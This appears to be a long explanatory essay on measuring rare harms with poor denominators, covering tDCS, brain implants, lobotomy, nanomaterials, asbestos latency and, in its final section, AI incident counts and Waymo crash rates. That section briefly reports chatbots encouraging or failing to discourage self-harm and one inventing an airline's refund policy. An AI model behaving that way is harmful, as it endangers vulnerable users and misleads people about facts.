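Laboratory tests can identify some people who under-report their drug use. In *Substance use assessment*, hair tests showed that 16 participants, or 21.3%, had under-reported at least one drug. But the tests also missed some users, since 53.3% of participants said they had used cannabis and only 42.7% tested positive. *Assessment of rates of recanting and hair testing as a biological measure* concludes that hair is an unreliable measure in the general population. *Sources of Error in Substance Use Prevalence Surveys*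 describes a check of the American government survey against urine tests, which found that most people aged 12 to 25 had reported their recent marijuana and cocaine use accurately.

SAMHSA does not publish lifetime figures for prescription drug misuse because people may under-report it when asked to remember their whole lives. The survey also leaves out prisoners, homeless people outside shelters, and active-duty military personnel. The 1.4% is probably somewhat low, but the flat trend can still be right if people are about as honest each year.

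### Zero events and the rule of three

Transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) passes a weak current, usually 1 to 2 milliamps, between electrodes on the scalp. The current makes nerve cells in the brain slightly more or less likely to fire. Doctors have tried it mainly for depression and pain, while healthy people buy or build headsets hoping to improve their concentration or memory.

A 2016 review of transcranial direct current stimulation found no serious harm in about 33,200 sessions. It covered nearly 7,000 people, more than 1,000 of whom had five or more sessions, according to *Systematic Review on the Safety and Tolerability of Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation*. Marom Bikson, the biomedical engineer at the City College of New York who led the 2016 review, holds shares in a company that makes stimulators.

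A record with no serious harm doesn't mean that the risk is zero. By the rule of three, which Lipsitch and Inglesby applied to laboratory infections, the 95% upper limit after *n* sessions without serious harm is about 3 / *n*. (A two-sided 95% interval leaves only 2.5% at the upper end, which changes the 3 to 3.7.)

| Denominator | *n* | Upper limit for serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 33,200 | 9 per 100,000 |
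| All participants | about 7,000 | 4 per 10,000 |
| People with repeated sessions | about 1,000 | 3 per 1,000 |

The limit per session is reassuring if harm comes from random mishaps, such as a faulty electrode. But if harm occurs only in people with a hidden weakness, such as a tendency to seizures, thirty safe sessions with one person amount to little more than one test, because that person either has the weakness or doesn't. For somebody planning months of stimulation, the limit of 3 per 1,000 is more relevant, since most of the 7,000 participants had only a few sessions. All of these limits are upper bounds, and the actual risk could be far lower.

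The calculation also assumes that researchers would have noticed any serious harm. Critics of the 2016 review objected that many trials had not reported how they looked for adverse effects, but later work has not overturned the result. The guideline *Low intensity transcranial electric stimulation* (2025) found no serious adverse events caused by stimulation, and no added risk when people used it at home.

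### Stimulation at home

Trial participants differ from people who use a headset at home. Researchers usually exclude volunteers with a history of seizures or metal in the head, and they control the current, the electrodes and the number of sessions. According to *Home use of low-intensity transcranial electrical stimulation in clinical practice* (Ramasawmy, Bikson and colleagues, 2026), do-it-yourself users tend to prolong their sessions, and some do more than 100 sessions. The limit of 9 per 100,000 sessions may not hold at home, and even if it did, the risk would add up to almost 1% over 100 sessions.

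In *TDCS at home for depressive disorders*, Kumpf, Palm and colleagues (2023) describe a Munich trial in which 32 patients with depression were to give themselves electrical brain stimulation at home, half of them with a sham treatment. The researchers stopped the trial after recruiting 11 patients. Four of the five who received real current had skin burns, one of them twice. All the burns healed.

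Kumpf and colleagues report a burn rate of 1.8%, or five burns in 280 sessions. The 280 sessions include sham sessions, in which a burn was hardly possible. The five patients who received real current had about 121 sessions, so their rate was about 4% per session. Four of those five patients were burned (80%, with a 95% interval from 28% to 99%).

Two of the four burned patients said nothing until staff saw the burns at a routine visit, although the researchers had repeatedly reminded them to call. One had put a plaster over the wound and carried on for two more sessions. If half the burned patients in a trial don't report their burns, a register that relies on reports from ordinary customers will miss most burns.

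Ramasawmy and colleagues maintain that burns don't happen when people follow best practice, and that the Munich burns happened because people didn't follow it. Kumpf and colleagues found no clear user error in the electrical recordings, and suspected that the new caps might have contributed. The caps came from neuroConn, which employs one of Ramasawmy's co-authors and pays another as a consultant. Also, if every burn counts as proof that somebody broke the protocol, no number of burns could show that the protocol is unsafe.

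In *Treating depression at home with transcranial direct current stimulation*, device recordings showed that more than half of the patients had not kept to the agreed plan, despite regular video calls. Recordings like these could supply the missing denominator for rates of accidents and misuse at home. In December 2025 the FDA approved its first home tDCS device, made by Flow Neuroscience to treat depression, so many more sessions may soon be recorded. Most of these will be treatment sessions, so the risks to healthy people using home-made equipment will remain uncertain.

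### Implants

The risks of brain surgery are large enough to measure with a few hundred patients. In deep brain stimulation, surgeons place electrodes in the brain and connect them to a pulse generator, usually in the chest. More than 160,000 people had received it by 2019, most of them for Parkinson's disease or other movement disorders. A 2012 review led by the neurosurgeon Ludvic Zrinzo found that about 5% of patients had bleeding in the brain and about 1% died or were permanently disabled as a result. Infections around the hardware affect roughly 5% of patients, though the rate varies widely between hospitals.

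An American trial published in 2009 shows why a comparison group matters. Of the 121 Parkinson's patients who had deep brain stimulation surgery, 49 (40%) suffered a serious adverse event within six months, and one died of a brain haemorrhage. But 15 of the 134 patients (11%) who received only the best available medical treatment also suffered a serious adverse event, because people with advanced Parkinson's often fall or become ill anyway. The surgery therefore accounts for about 29 of the 40 percentage points. Patients who had it also gained more than four hours a day of good movement. A healthy person who wanted a better memory would face much the same surgery with no proven benefit.

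Hardly any healthy people have tried brain implants. In 2014 Phil Kennedy, an American neurologist who had pioneered the implants, paid a surgeon in Belize to put electrodes into his own healthy brain for research. He temporarily lost the ability to speak, and surgeons later removed much of the hardware.

Most newer implants are meant to let paralysed people control a computer. The longest record comes from BrainGate, an American research programme. Between 2004 and 2021, 14 people lived with its implants for a total of 12,203 days, or 33 patient-years, and had six serious adverse events related to the device. The rate was about 0.18 events per patient-year, with an interval from 0.07 to 0.39. None of the six caused death or permanent disability.

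Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, has a shorter record. Its device has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads. In January 2024 surgeons implanted one in Noland Arbaugh, who had been paralysed in a diving accident. Within weeks about 85% of the threads had pulled out of his brain tissue, but he could still move a cursor with his thoughts after engineers changed the software. Surgeons placed the threads deeper in the second patient, and the company reported no such problem. By January 2026 it had 21 people in its trials. Even if none of them had suffered a serious injury, the upper limit on the rate of serious injury would be about 13%.

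Its rival Synchron avoids opening the skull by passing its device through a blood vessel. None of the ten people in its first two trials died or was permanently disabled by the implant in the first year, so the upper limit on the risk is 26%. (With numbers this small, 3 / *n* is a little too high. The exact limit is the risk *p* at which there would be only a 5% chance of all ten people escaping harm, so (1 − *p*)^10 = 0.05.) We can't tell from the two limits which implant is safer.

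### Reports without a denominator

The FDA collects reports of problems with approved devices in a public database, MAUDE. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause either. The FDA warns against using the database to calculate or compare rates, so if one implant has more reports than another, that doesn't show that it is more dangerous.

MAUDE doesn't record how many people have each implant, so an implant with more reports may just have more users. Even if the number of users were known, dividing by it would give a rate of reports, not injuries, because a hospital and a manufacturer may both report the same broken wire, and a patient who switches off a useless implant may produce no report. A report also doesn't establish that the device caused the injury.

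The database has also had large gaps. For about 20 years the FDA let some manufacturers file summaries outside the public database, and in 2019 it released those records, which covered more than 5 million incidents. Researchers testing unapproved implants, such as Neuralink's, report incidents through a separate, confidential channel.

MAUDE is still good for spotting a new kind of fault. Three reports of the same unusual failure may be enough to justify an investigation, however many devices are in use.

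### When the company leaves

The Argus II, made by the Californian company Second Sight, gave crude vision to some people with an inherited form of blindness. A camera on a pair of glasses sent signals to electrodes on the retina, letting users make out shapes and flashes of light. In the main trial, 24 of 30 patients still had a working implant after five years.

Second Sight stopped making the Argus II in 2019 and laid off most of its staff in 2020, when it was close to bankruptcy. More than 350 people had received the implant. *IEEE Spectrum* reported in 2022 that these users could no longer count on repairs or replacement parts. One user, Ross Doerr, needed a brain scan to check for a tumour, but could not get the company to tell him whether an MRI would be safe with his implant.

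A device database is badly suited to recording this kind of harm, because components may not have failed and the staff who would normally have filed the reports had lost their jobs. A single business decision also affected every user at once, so the harms were not independent events. The five-year trial could not have predicted them, no matter how many patients it included.

### Lobotomy

The worst known harm from altering the brain came from an accepted medical treatment. In November 1935 the Portuguese neurologist Egas Moniz began directing a surgeon to destroy connections in the frontal lobes of psychiatric patients. After following some of the first 20 patients for only a few weeks, he reported that 7 were cured and 7 were better. He shared the 1949 Nobel Prize in medicine for the procedure.

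Walter Freeman, a neurologist in Washington, promoted lobotomy in the United States. From 1946 he used a faster version, in which he hammered a spike through the thin bone above the eye and swept it through the brain. American doctors performed about 5,000 lobotomies in 1949 alone, and about 40,000 in all.

The best numbers come from a British government study of 10,365 patients who had the operation in England and Wales between 1942 and 1954. It classed 41% as recovered or greatly improved, 28% as slightly improved, 25% as unchanged and 2% as worse. The other 4%, or about 400 people, had died. At Umedalen, a Swedish mental hospital, 57 of 771 patients (7.4%) died after the operation. At the British rate, about 1,600 of the American patients would have died.

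Deaths were easier to count than other harms. Many survivors became apathetic, childlike or incontinent, but hospitals were overcrowded, and doctors often judged success by whether a patient was calmer or could go home. A woman who stopped screaming but also stopped caring about her children could be counted as improved. Rosemary Kennedy, a sister of the future president, had a lobotomy in 1941 at age 23. It left her unable to walk or speak properly, and she spent most of her remaining 63 years in institutional care.

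The Soviet Union banned the operation in 1950. Elsewhere, doctors largely abandoned it after chlorpromazine, the first effective antipsychotic drug, became available in the mid-1950s. The British study came out in 1961, after most of the operations had taken place.

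## Reading a nearly empty record: nanotechnology

The British lobotomy study covered more than 10,000 patients. Nanotechnology has only a handful of reported injuries, and the self-copying machines that worried Bill Joy have no record.

Eric Drexler, an American engineer, described those machines in *Engines of Creation* (1986). His "assemblers" would build objects by putting molecules in place, and some would build copies of themselves. If each machine took 1,000 seconds to make a copy, one would become more than 68 billion after 36 doublings, or ten hours. Drexler warned that runaway copying could destroy the living world, a scenario known as grey goo. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that assemblers could never work, and Drexler later said that molecular factories would not need to copy themselves. Nobody has built an assembler, so there have been no accidents and no uses, and the accident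 rate is undefined (0 / 0) rather than low.

Engineered nanomaterials are a separate matter because they are already widely used. They are particles, tubes or sheets deliberately made with at least one dimension below about 100 nanometres, roughly a thousandth of the width of a hair. Manufacturers put titanium dioxide in sunscreen, silica in paint and carbon nanotubes in batteries. Diesel engines and welding torches also emit particles of this size as a by-product, which makes it harder to trace an illness to engineered ones.

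### The few human cases

In March 2006, people in Germany began to fall ill after using Magic Nano, a spray for sealing glass and ceramics. Poison centres soon had 39 reports of breathing trouble after use of such sprays, including six cases of fluid in the lungs, according to *Exercise caution when using "nano-sealing sprays" containing a propellant!* (2006) by Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR). BfR at first described the sprays as containing nanoparticles.

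The count passed 110, but BfR's *Nano particles were not the cause of health problems* (2006) reports that neither the manufacturers' recipes nor tests by two laboratories showed any nanoparticles. "Nano" referred to the thin film the spray left behind. Shops had sold the same liquid in pump bottles for years without any reported illness, so the danger probably came from something about the aerosol can. A summary in *EUROTOX 2008 Abstracts of the 45th Congress* (2008) of BfR's later work notes that the illness closely resembled one already known from waterproofing sprays.

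The Chinese cases were much more severe. Seven women at a print plant worked in a small room, spraying a plastic coating onto polystyrene boards that a machine then heated. The ventilation broke down, and apparently nobody repaired it. After 5 to 13 months in the job, all seven had scarred lungs with fluid around them, and two died. Their doctors found particles about 30 nanometres across in the coating and in the women's lungs, and in 2009 linked the disease to nanoparticles.

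In *Occupational Disease and Nanoparticles*, written for the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), Howard, Geraci and Schulte explain why the evidence could not establish that link. The doctors did not know how many particles had been in the air or what they were made of. The coating also contained toluene and other solvents, and heated plastics can give off toxic fumes. Paint spraying had caused severe lung disease before anyone engineered nanoparticles for paint.

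The women's lead doctor later filled one of these gaps. Song and Tang (2011), in *Nanoexposure, Unusual Diseases, and New Health and Safety Concerns*, identified silica nanoparticles in the women's lungs and matched them to the coating. They doubted that the solvents caused the illness, because the women had no coughing, eye irritation or dizziness. In *Nanosilica and Polyacrylate/Nanosilica*, the same group put silica nanoparticles into animals' windpipes, and fluid collected around their lungs and hearts within five days.

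Silica is therefore a plausible contributor, and Song and Tang claim only that it "may have contributed in part". But the silica in the women's lungs mainly shows that they breathed in the spray, which nobody doubted, and they would have breathed in its other ingredients too. Whatever the cause, 2020 Science's *new study seeks to link seven cases of ocupational lung disease* (2009) is probably right that ordinary workplace precautions would have prevented the illnesses.

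Two other cases involve nickel. Phillips, Green and colleagues (2010) re-examined the death of a 38-year-old man who had sprayed nickel onto turbine parts using an electric arc. He died of lung failure 13 days later, with nickel particles smaller than 25 nanometres in his lungs. The particles were a by-product of spraying molten metal, so his death is evidence about inhaling nanoparticles but not about nanotechnology.

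The other patient was a 26-year-old chemist who weighed out nickel nanoparticles on an open bench, wearing latex gloves but no mask. Within a week her throat was congested and her belt buckle gave her a rash. Ordinary nickel is a common cause of allergy, and a toxicologist told Chemistry World (*Chemist’s metal hypersensitivity after weighing powder on open bench underlines safety needs*) that larger particles might have had the same effect. Geraci, Schulte and Murashov (2014), in *Nickel Nanoparticles*, think it prudent to assume that smaller particles are more potent, but agree that nobody has established this.

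| Case | People harmed | Engineered nanoparticles present? | Did their small size cause the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic Nano | More than 110 | No | No |
| Chinese print plant | 7, of whom 2 died | Probably | Unproven |
| Nickel spraying | 1, who died | No, a by-product | Unknown |
| Nickel powder | 1 | Yes | Unknown |

An assessor who accepted every early report would count about 120 injuries. One who required a well-supported link to an engineered nanomaterial would count only the chemist's, and one who required proof that the material's small size caused the injury would count none.

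### Carbon nanotubes in animals

The most serious warning comes from animal experiments with carbon nanotubes, which are rolled-up sheets of carbon atoms. Some nanotubes are long, stiff and thin, like asbestos fibres. Immune cells in the lung normally swallow dust and carry it away, but they can't fully swallow a long fibre. Asbestos fibres that stay in the body can cause mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining around the lungs or abdomen.

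In 2008 Japanese researchers reported that injecting a nanotube called MWNT-7 into the abdomens of mice caused mesothelioma. According to *Carcinogenicity assessment*, blue asbestos did the same in these mice, while round carbon particles, used for comparison, were harmless. *Exposure of Rats to Multi-Walled Carbon Nanotubes* recounts that critics objected to the dose, the preparation and the choice of a cancer-prone strain of mouse. Injection into the abdomen also differs from inhalation, which is how people might be exposed.

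Kasai, Umeda and colleagues therefore had rats breathe MWNT-7 for two years in *Lung carcinogenicity of inhaled multi-walled carbon nanotube in rats* (2016). Lung cancers increased in males at the two higher concentrations and in females at the highest, but no rat developed mesothelioma around the lungs. The route of exposure seems to matter, because in *Dose–Response Relationships for Lung Tumor and Pleural Mesothelioma Induction* (August 2026), rats that received the same material through the windpipe once a week for 13 weeks developed both lung tumours and mesothelioma. Higher doses caused more of each, while the lowest dose caused no mesothelioma and no significant rise in lung tumours.

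The European Union now classes long, stiff carbon tubes as presumed human carcinogens when inhaled. The rule took effect on 1 May 2026, according to the Nanotechnology Industries Association, and covers tubes at least 5 micrometres long and 30 nanometres wide. Researchers still dispute whether thinner, tangled nanotubes also cause cancer. Several injection studies found that they did not, but *Impact of carbon-based fibers morphologies on their carcinogenic potential* argues that some of those studies used too few animals or stopped too early. *Comparative Carcinogenicity of Double-Walled Carbon Nanotubes of Different Lengths* counts only eleven long-term studies of carbon nanotubes and lung cancer, so most types remain untested.

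### Studies of workers

Researchers have also looked for early damage in people who handle nanomaterials. *Worse pulmonary function in association with cumulative exposure to nanomaterials* (Squillacioti, Charreau and colleagues, 2024) studied 136 workers in Italy, Spain and Switzerland. For fifteen of them, the amount of air they could blow out in one second was below a limit that 95% of healthy non-smokers exceed. The study estimated each worker's exposure over ten years and compared workers a quarter of the way up the range with those three quarters of the way up. The more exposed workers had 1.68 times the odds of falling below the limit (95% interval 1.21 to 2.34).

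The exposure estimates are rough. The researchers measured particles for two to four days and multiplied the result by the worker's years in the job, which assumes the air was the same throughout. Their counter also can't distinguish engineered particles from diesel soot. Fifteen people is a very small sample for an analysis that also has to adjust for age, smoking, weight and exercise.

*Evaluation of biological markers for the risk assessment of carbon black* describes an earlier review of studies that looked for signs of inflammation or other damage in nanomaterial workers. All 11 studies that examined workers at a single point in time found a link between exposure and these signs, but only one of the four that followed workers over time did. The studies that followed workers deserve more weight, because a single examination can't show whether the workers differed before they started the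 job. None of these studies could show whether nanomaterials cause cancer decades later.

### What asbestos implies about an empty record

The small number of reported cases is reasonable evidence that nanomaterials seldom cause sudden, severe illness, at least where doctors would recognise it. It is much weaker evidence that they seldom cause cancer, which can take decades to appear. In *Prognosis and prognostic factors of patients with mesothelioma*, a study of 1,353 Dutch patients, the disease appeared between 19 and 78 years after first exposure to asbestos, with a median of 49 years, so checking these patients 15 years after exposure would have found no cases.

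Suppose that a new fibre will eventually give 1,000 people mesothelioma, and that all of them began working with it in the same year. *Disease Latency according to Asbestos Exposure Characteristics among Malignant Mesothelioma* found shorter delays in South Korea, normally distributed with a mean of 33.7 years and a standard deviation of 13.8. Fifteen years is about 1.36 standard deviations below that mean ((33.7 − 15) / 13.8). If the new fibre had the same delays, about 9% of the cases, or 90 people, would have appeared within 15 years.

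| Years since first contact | Cases so far | Cases still to come |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 88 | 912 |
| 20 | 160 | 840 |
| 30 | 394 | 606 |
| 40 | 676 | 324 |
| 50 | 881 | 119 |

Even this is optimistic, because many people in a growing industry have started recently. If the 1,000 had started at a steady pace over the 15 years, only about 35 would be ill by the end. The Korean average is probably also too short, because a study of patients diagnosed so far often misses people who will fall ill after 60 years.

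The yearly risk also rises steeply with time. *The Significance of Short Latency in Mesothelioma for Attribution of Causation* describes models in which it grows with the third to fourth power of the years since first contact, making it 27 to 81 times as high after 45 years as after 15.

By the rule of three, if nobody is ill at year 15, the expected number of cases by then could still be as high as 3. Since only 8.8% of cases appear that early, up to 34 people could eventually fall ill (3 / 0.088), or about 86 if the workers had started at a steady pace instead of all at once. Both figures assume that doctors recognise every case, but they might blame a nanotube worker's mesothelioma on asbestos in an old building.

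None of this shows that nanotubes will harm people as asbestos did. Any cancers they cause might appear sooner than asbestos cancers did, or workers might breathe in too little to develop cancer. But many people who handle nanotubes began within the past 20 years, so the absence of known cancers is little evidence either way.

### No denominator

Thirty-four eventual cases would be a grave risk among 500 workers (6.8%) but a very small one among 5 million (about 7 per million). Nobody knows which workforce size is closer to the truth, because no country publishes a full count of the people who handle engineered nanomaterials.

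*Comparative mouse lung injury by nickel nanoparticles with differential surface modification* repeats a figure of 6 million nanotechnology workers worldwide, which was a forecast for 2020. Dividing the one well-supported injury by 6 million would give a very low but unreliable rate, because the injury count leaves out unrecognised illness and the workforce may include many people who never go near loose powder and so were never at risk.

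Since 2013 France has required companies to declare how much nanomaterial they make, import or distribute. These declarations are useful, but tonnage is a poor measure of how many people are exposed. A tonne locked inside plastic may reach nobody's lungs, while a few grams on an open bench were enough to harm the chemist. Calculating a proper rate would require a list of workers for each material, measurements of the air they breathe, and decades of follow-up. According to *Impact of Respiratory Dust on Health*, no such study exists for workers who inhale manufactured silica nanoparticles, partly because these studies are large and expensive and the inhaled dose is hard to measure.

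### How often are early warnings false?

Without a rate, a regulator deciding how seriously to take a warning such as the one about nanotubes could use a record of how earlier warnings turned out. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases that other writers had called false alarms and agreed that only four were.

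A case qualified only if a regulator had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk did not exist. About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks, including acid rain. In another third, such as the suspected link between mobile phones and cancer, the evidence was still unsettled. Most of the rest had led to no regulation or involved more than one kind of risk.

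The four accepted false alarms were saccharin, food irradiation, a corn disease and swine flu. In 1976 the US government vaccinated about 40 million people against a flu epidemic that never came, and the programme caused some deaths. The corn disease and the flu were natural threats, so only saccharin and food irradiation were false alarms about a technology.

The Scientific Alliance, a British group critical of much environmental regulation, attacked the review in an article on Cambridge Network. It objected that the review counted a scare as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted, that the confidence ratings were the reviewers' own judgement, and that the review had no good reason to treat genetically modified crops as unsettled. The article wrongly lists the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine among the cases the review treats as unsettled. The chapter's text classes it as an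 alarm that led to no regulation. But the example does support the first objection, because the review does not count the claim that MMR causes autism as a false alarm, even though it was false and frightened many parents.

Hansen and Tickner used this rule because they wanted to know how often precaution leads to needless regulation. Their result doesn't measure how often warnings are false. If every unsettled case proved harmless, the number of false warnings would rise from four to about 33, well over a third of the list.

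The selection of cases is also a problem. Most of the 88 came from a few books and reports, several by critics of regulation. Such a list should contain many false alarms, so it counts in the review's favour that few of the cases proved to be false alarms. But Hansen and Tickner also conclude that false alarms are rare compared with warnings that people wrongly ignored, and the agency's first volume consisted entirely of ignored warnings. A comparison of the two collections therefore mostly reflects how people chose the cases. A fair test would list every warning from a given period before anyone knew the outcome and then follow them all.

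Magic Nano would be hard to classify even then. The warning about the spray was correct and removing the spray from shops prevented injuries, but the warning about nanoparticles was false. It will take a long time to learn whether the nanotube warning was correct, because any cancers could appear long after exposure.

### Deliberate misuse

There is no publicly confirmed case of anyone using an engineered nanomaterial to hurt people on purpose. Song and Tang warned that criminals or terrorists might use silica nanoparticles as a weapon, but they gave no example. A poisoner who used nanoparticles might escape notice, since a hospital could record the case simply as nickel or silver poisoning.

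The known violence related to nanotechnology has been against nanotechnologists. In August 2011 a parcel bomb injured two academics at a campus of the Monterrey Institute of Technology near Mexico City. The group that claimed responsibility opposed nanotechnology and listed grey goo among its fears.

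## Separating more harm from more use: artificial intelligence

Unlike nanotechnology, which has almost no recorded injuries, artificial intelligence has many recorded incidents, and the number is growing. The AI Incident Database recorded 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Until 2022, the database had fewer than 100 a year. The OECD's monitor, which automatically gathers news in many languages, listed 435 incidents and hazards in January 2026 alone.

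The database's count rose by 55% in a year, which is too much to put down to chance. AI may have become more dangerous, but people may also have used it more, or journalists and volunteers may have caught a larger share of what went wrong. The count is the product of all three:

recorded incidents = use × harm per use × share of harm recorded

The same equation works for the change from one year to the next:

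1.55 = change in use × change in harm per use × change in share recorded

If use grew by 55% and the share of incidents recorded stayed the same, harm per use did not change. If use grew by more than 55%, recorded incidents per use fell.

### Trying it with usage figures

ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and 850 million in December 2025, according to figures that Mengesha and colleagues collected. If the number rose steadily between those dates, it averaged about 220 million in 2024 and 575 million in 2025, which is growth by a factor of 2.6. Recorded incidents grew by a factor of 1.55, so recorded incidents per user fell by about 41% (1.55 / 2.61 = 0.59).

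People may also have used ChatGPT more intensively. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that daily messages grew by a factor of 5.8 between 2024 and 2025. Recorded incidents per message fell by 73%.

Neither figure is the change in harm per use, because the share of harm recorded may have changed too.

| If the share of harm recorded | Harm per user | Harm per message |
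|---|---|---|
| halved | rose 19% | fell 46% |
| stayed the same | fell 41% | fell 73% |
| doubled | fell 70% | fell 87% |

It is hard to say which row is right. In *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), Daniel Atherton, an editor of the database, says the rise in incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny, which would support the bottom row. Trout and colleagues suspect the opposite, that journalists increasingly ignore AI failures as the technology becomes routine. The OECD reports that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but that could be simply because there is more business news about AI.

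The choice of denominator is a bigger problem. The database includes wrongful arrests based on facial recognition and collisions with delivery robots, and the number of ChatGPT users has little to do with either. The calculation shows that harm per use could have fallen a lot even though the count rose 55%, but it doesn't show that it did.

### What the editor was looking for

The count also depends on how editors spend their time. The database added 101 entries from August to October 2025, 108 in the next three months, 109 in the three after that, and 148 from May to July 2026. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) warns against reading clusters in that last batch as a measure of how often harm occurred, since they partly reflect what the database's staff chose to research.

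Kosovo is the clearest example. News about fake videos around the country's election led Atherton to search local media and then work backwards through earlier cases. As a result, 14 of the batch's 25 entries on political influence campaigns concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. This count doesn't show that Kosovo had more than half the world's AI propaganda that spring.

Many entries also describe older events. Of the first 122 in the batch, only about a third describe events dated between May and July 2026, and others go back several years, including a wrongful arrest in 2021. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that the database's totals for past years keep changing, so the 233 and the 362 may change too.

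### Four combinations of use and harm

Mengesha and colleagues try to separate use from harm by asking a much narrower question, which must specify who is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event counts, and over what period. The analyst then estimates the amount of use and the amount of harm in two successive periods and classifies the change.

| | Harm per use rising | Harm per use falling |
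|---|---|---|
| **More use** | Escalating | Mitigating |
| **Less use** | Concentrating | Receding |

If the data are too poor to show the direction of either trend, the harm is labelled "unclassifiable". The labels describe only the direction of change, so a "mitigating" harm can still affect more people every year if use grows faster than harm per use falls.

Their main example concerns Americans who talk to a chatbot about suicide or self-harm. The researchers wanted to know in how many of these conversations the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They started with estimates of weekly American users across all chatbots, which rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI had reported that 0.15% of its users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying that percentage to every chatbot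 gives about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

OpenAI had also published test results for successive models. The researchers inferred from these that ChatGPT gave undesirable answers about 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. By this estimate, it gave about 2.4 million such answers in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number rose by two-thirds while their share of conversations fell from 60% to 33%, so the classification is "mitigating".

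The researchers allowed for errors of up to a factor of two in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the conversation estimates. A simulation then gave a 59% chance of "mitigating", 32% of "unclassifiable" and 10% of "escalating".

The result depends on less evidence than this suggests, mainly OpenAI's own test results averaged over the year. The harm estimate is the conversation estimate multiplied by the share of bad answers, so dividing harm by conversations largely cancels out the user numbers. OpenAI's share of users dropped from around 80% to 60% over the two years, so if other companies' chatbots didn't improve as much, harm per conversation may have fallen much less. Mengesha and colleagues also point out that many of the best-known deaths involved teenagers, who are drawn to chatbots that play characters. An average over all users could hide a worsening problem among teenagers.

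The tests used conversations chosen to be difficult, so 60% is probably too high for ordinary ones. They also measured bad answers rather than injuries, so the estimate can't show how many people were harmed.

### The insurers' index

Trout and colleagues attempt a broader measure, a rough equivalent of road deaths per mile for all the most advanced general-purpose AI. Cristian Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, whose business is insuring AI, and the paper argues that insurers can cover AI agents profitably.

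The team built two indices, each starting at 1 in 2023. The incident index averages four series: news reports from the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish on things like banned accounts and illegal content. The usage index combines the number of people using ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, messages sent, the amount of text that models process, and what businesses spend on access to the models.

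By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.8 and the usage index 19.3. The ratio of incidents to use had therefore fallen to about 0.2, a drop of 80% in two years. To check whether one odd series was responsible, the team recalculated the ratio with each series left out in turn, and it still fell to between 11% and 31% of its 2023 level. When they left out every possible pair, the ratio fell in 35 of 36 cases, and missing data for 2023 partly caused the exception.

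These checks can't detect a fault that most of the series share, and Trout and colleagues list several serious ones:

- News coverage may miss a growing share of incidents as AI becomes routine.
- A company that invests more in finding abuse will report more of it, even if the amount of abuse hasn't changed.
- The number of lawsuits depends on how lawyers respond to AI as well as on how much harm it does.
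- Models that reason at length process far more text for the same task, which inflates the measure of use.
- Businesses have good reason to keep their own AI failures quiet.

The index also mixes harms that occurred with harms that somebody prevented, and its lawsuits include copyright disputes.

The size of the fall depends on which series the team compares. News incidents roughly doubled while business spending rose 25-fold, so their ratio fell by 91%. The only comparison within one company shows a much smaller fall. OpenAI's moderation figures grew by a factor of 5.1 between 2024 and 2025 and messages by 5.8, so the ratio fell by about 12%. Better detection may have masked a larger improvement, but 12% is far below 80%, even allowing for the shorter period.

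A falling ratio doesn't show that total losses are falling either. The same paper argues that the worst incidents are becoming more severe, from a chatbot that invented an airline's refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. If AI harm has a heavy tail, an index that counts each of these as one incident will miss the rise in severity, which is the change that matters most to an insurer.

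### Driverless cars, where the miles are known

The best data on AI accident rates come from driverless taxis, because one company, Waymo, publishes how far its cars drive. By June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities.

| Crashes involving | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
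|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| An airbag going off in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |

Three serious crashes is a small count, and the Poisson interval for the average runs from 0.6 to 8.8, but even 8.8 is far below 58. A few more serious crashes could emerge, since Waymo classifies a crash as "unknown" if it hasn't obtained the police report in time. Deaths are still too rare to compare. Americans have a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have caused only about three over this distance.

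The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American car insurers, did its own study. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile of the kind people would normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The injury figure is very close to Waymo's own.

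The results varied by city. Police-reportable crashes were 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin they were 4% higher, but Waymo had only begun limited operation there in 2024, so the sample was small. Waymo has now driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes there than human drivers would have had.

The two studies aren't fully independent, because both use crash reports that the companies file and mileage that Waymo publishes. Federal regulators can investigate a missing crash report, but Waymo provides its mileage voluntarily.

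### Making the comparison fair

A car company has to report bumps that a human driver would ignore. Until 2025, these included scraping the underside of the car while entering a car park. The insurance institute removed duplicates and events that were not really crashes, such as those off public roads. It judged that only 159 of the remaining 736 crashes, from all companies, were serious enough for an ordinary driver to report. If Waymo's crashes were typical, comparing all of them with the rate of police-reported crashes by human drivers would have made its cars look almost 50% more dangerous than people instead of 68% safer.

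Human drivers also fail to report many crashes. Waymo assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported and raises its human benchmark to account for them. Its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than the adjusted benchmark, and would still have had about 74% fewer without the adjustment.

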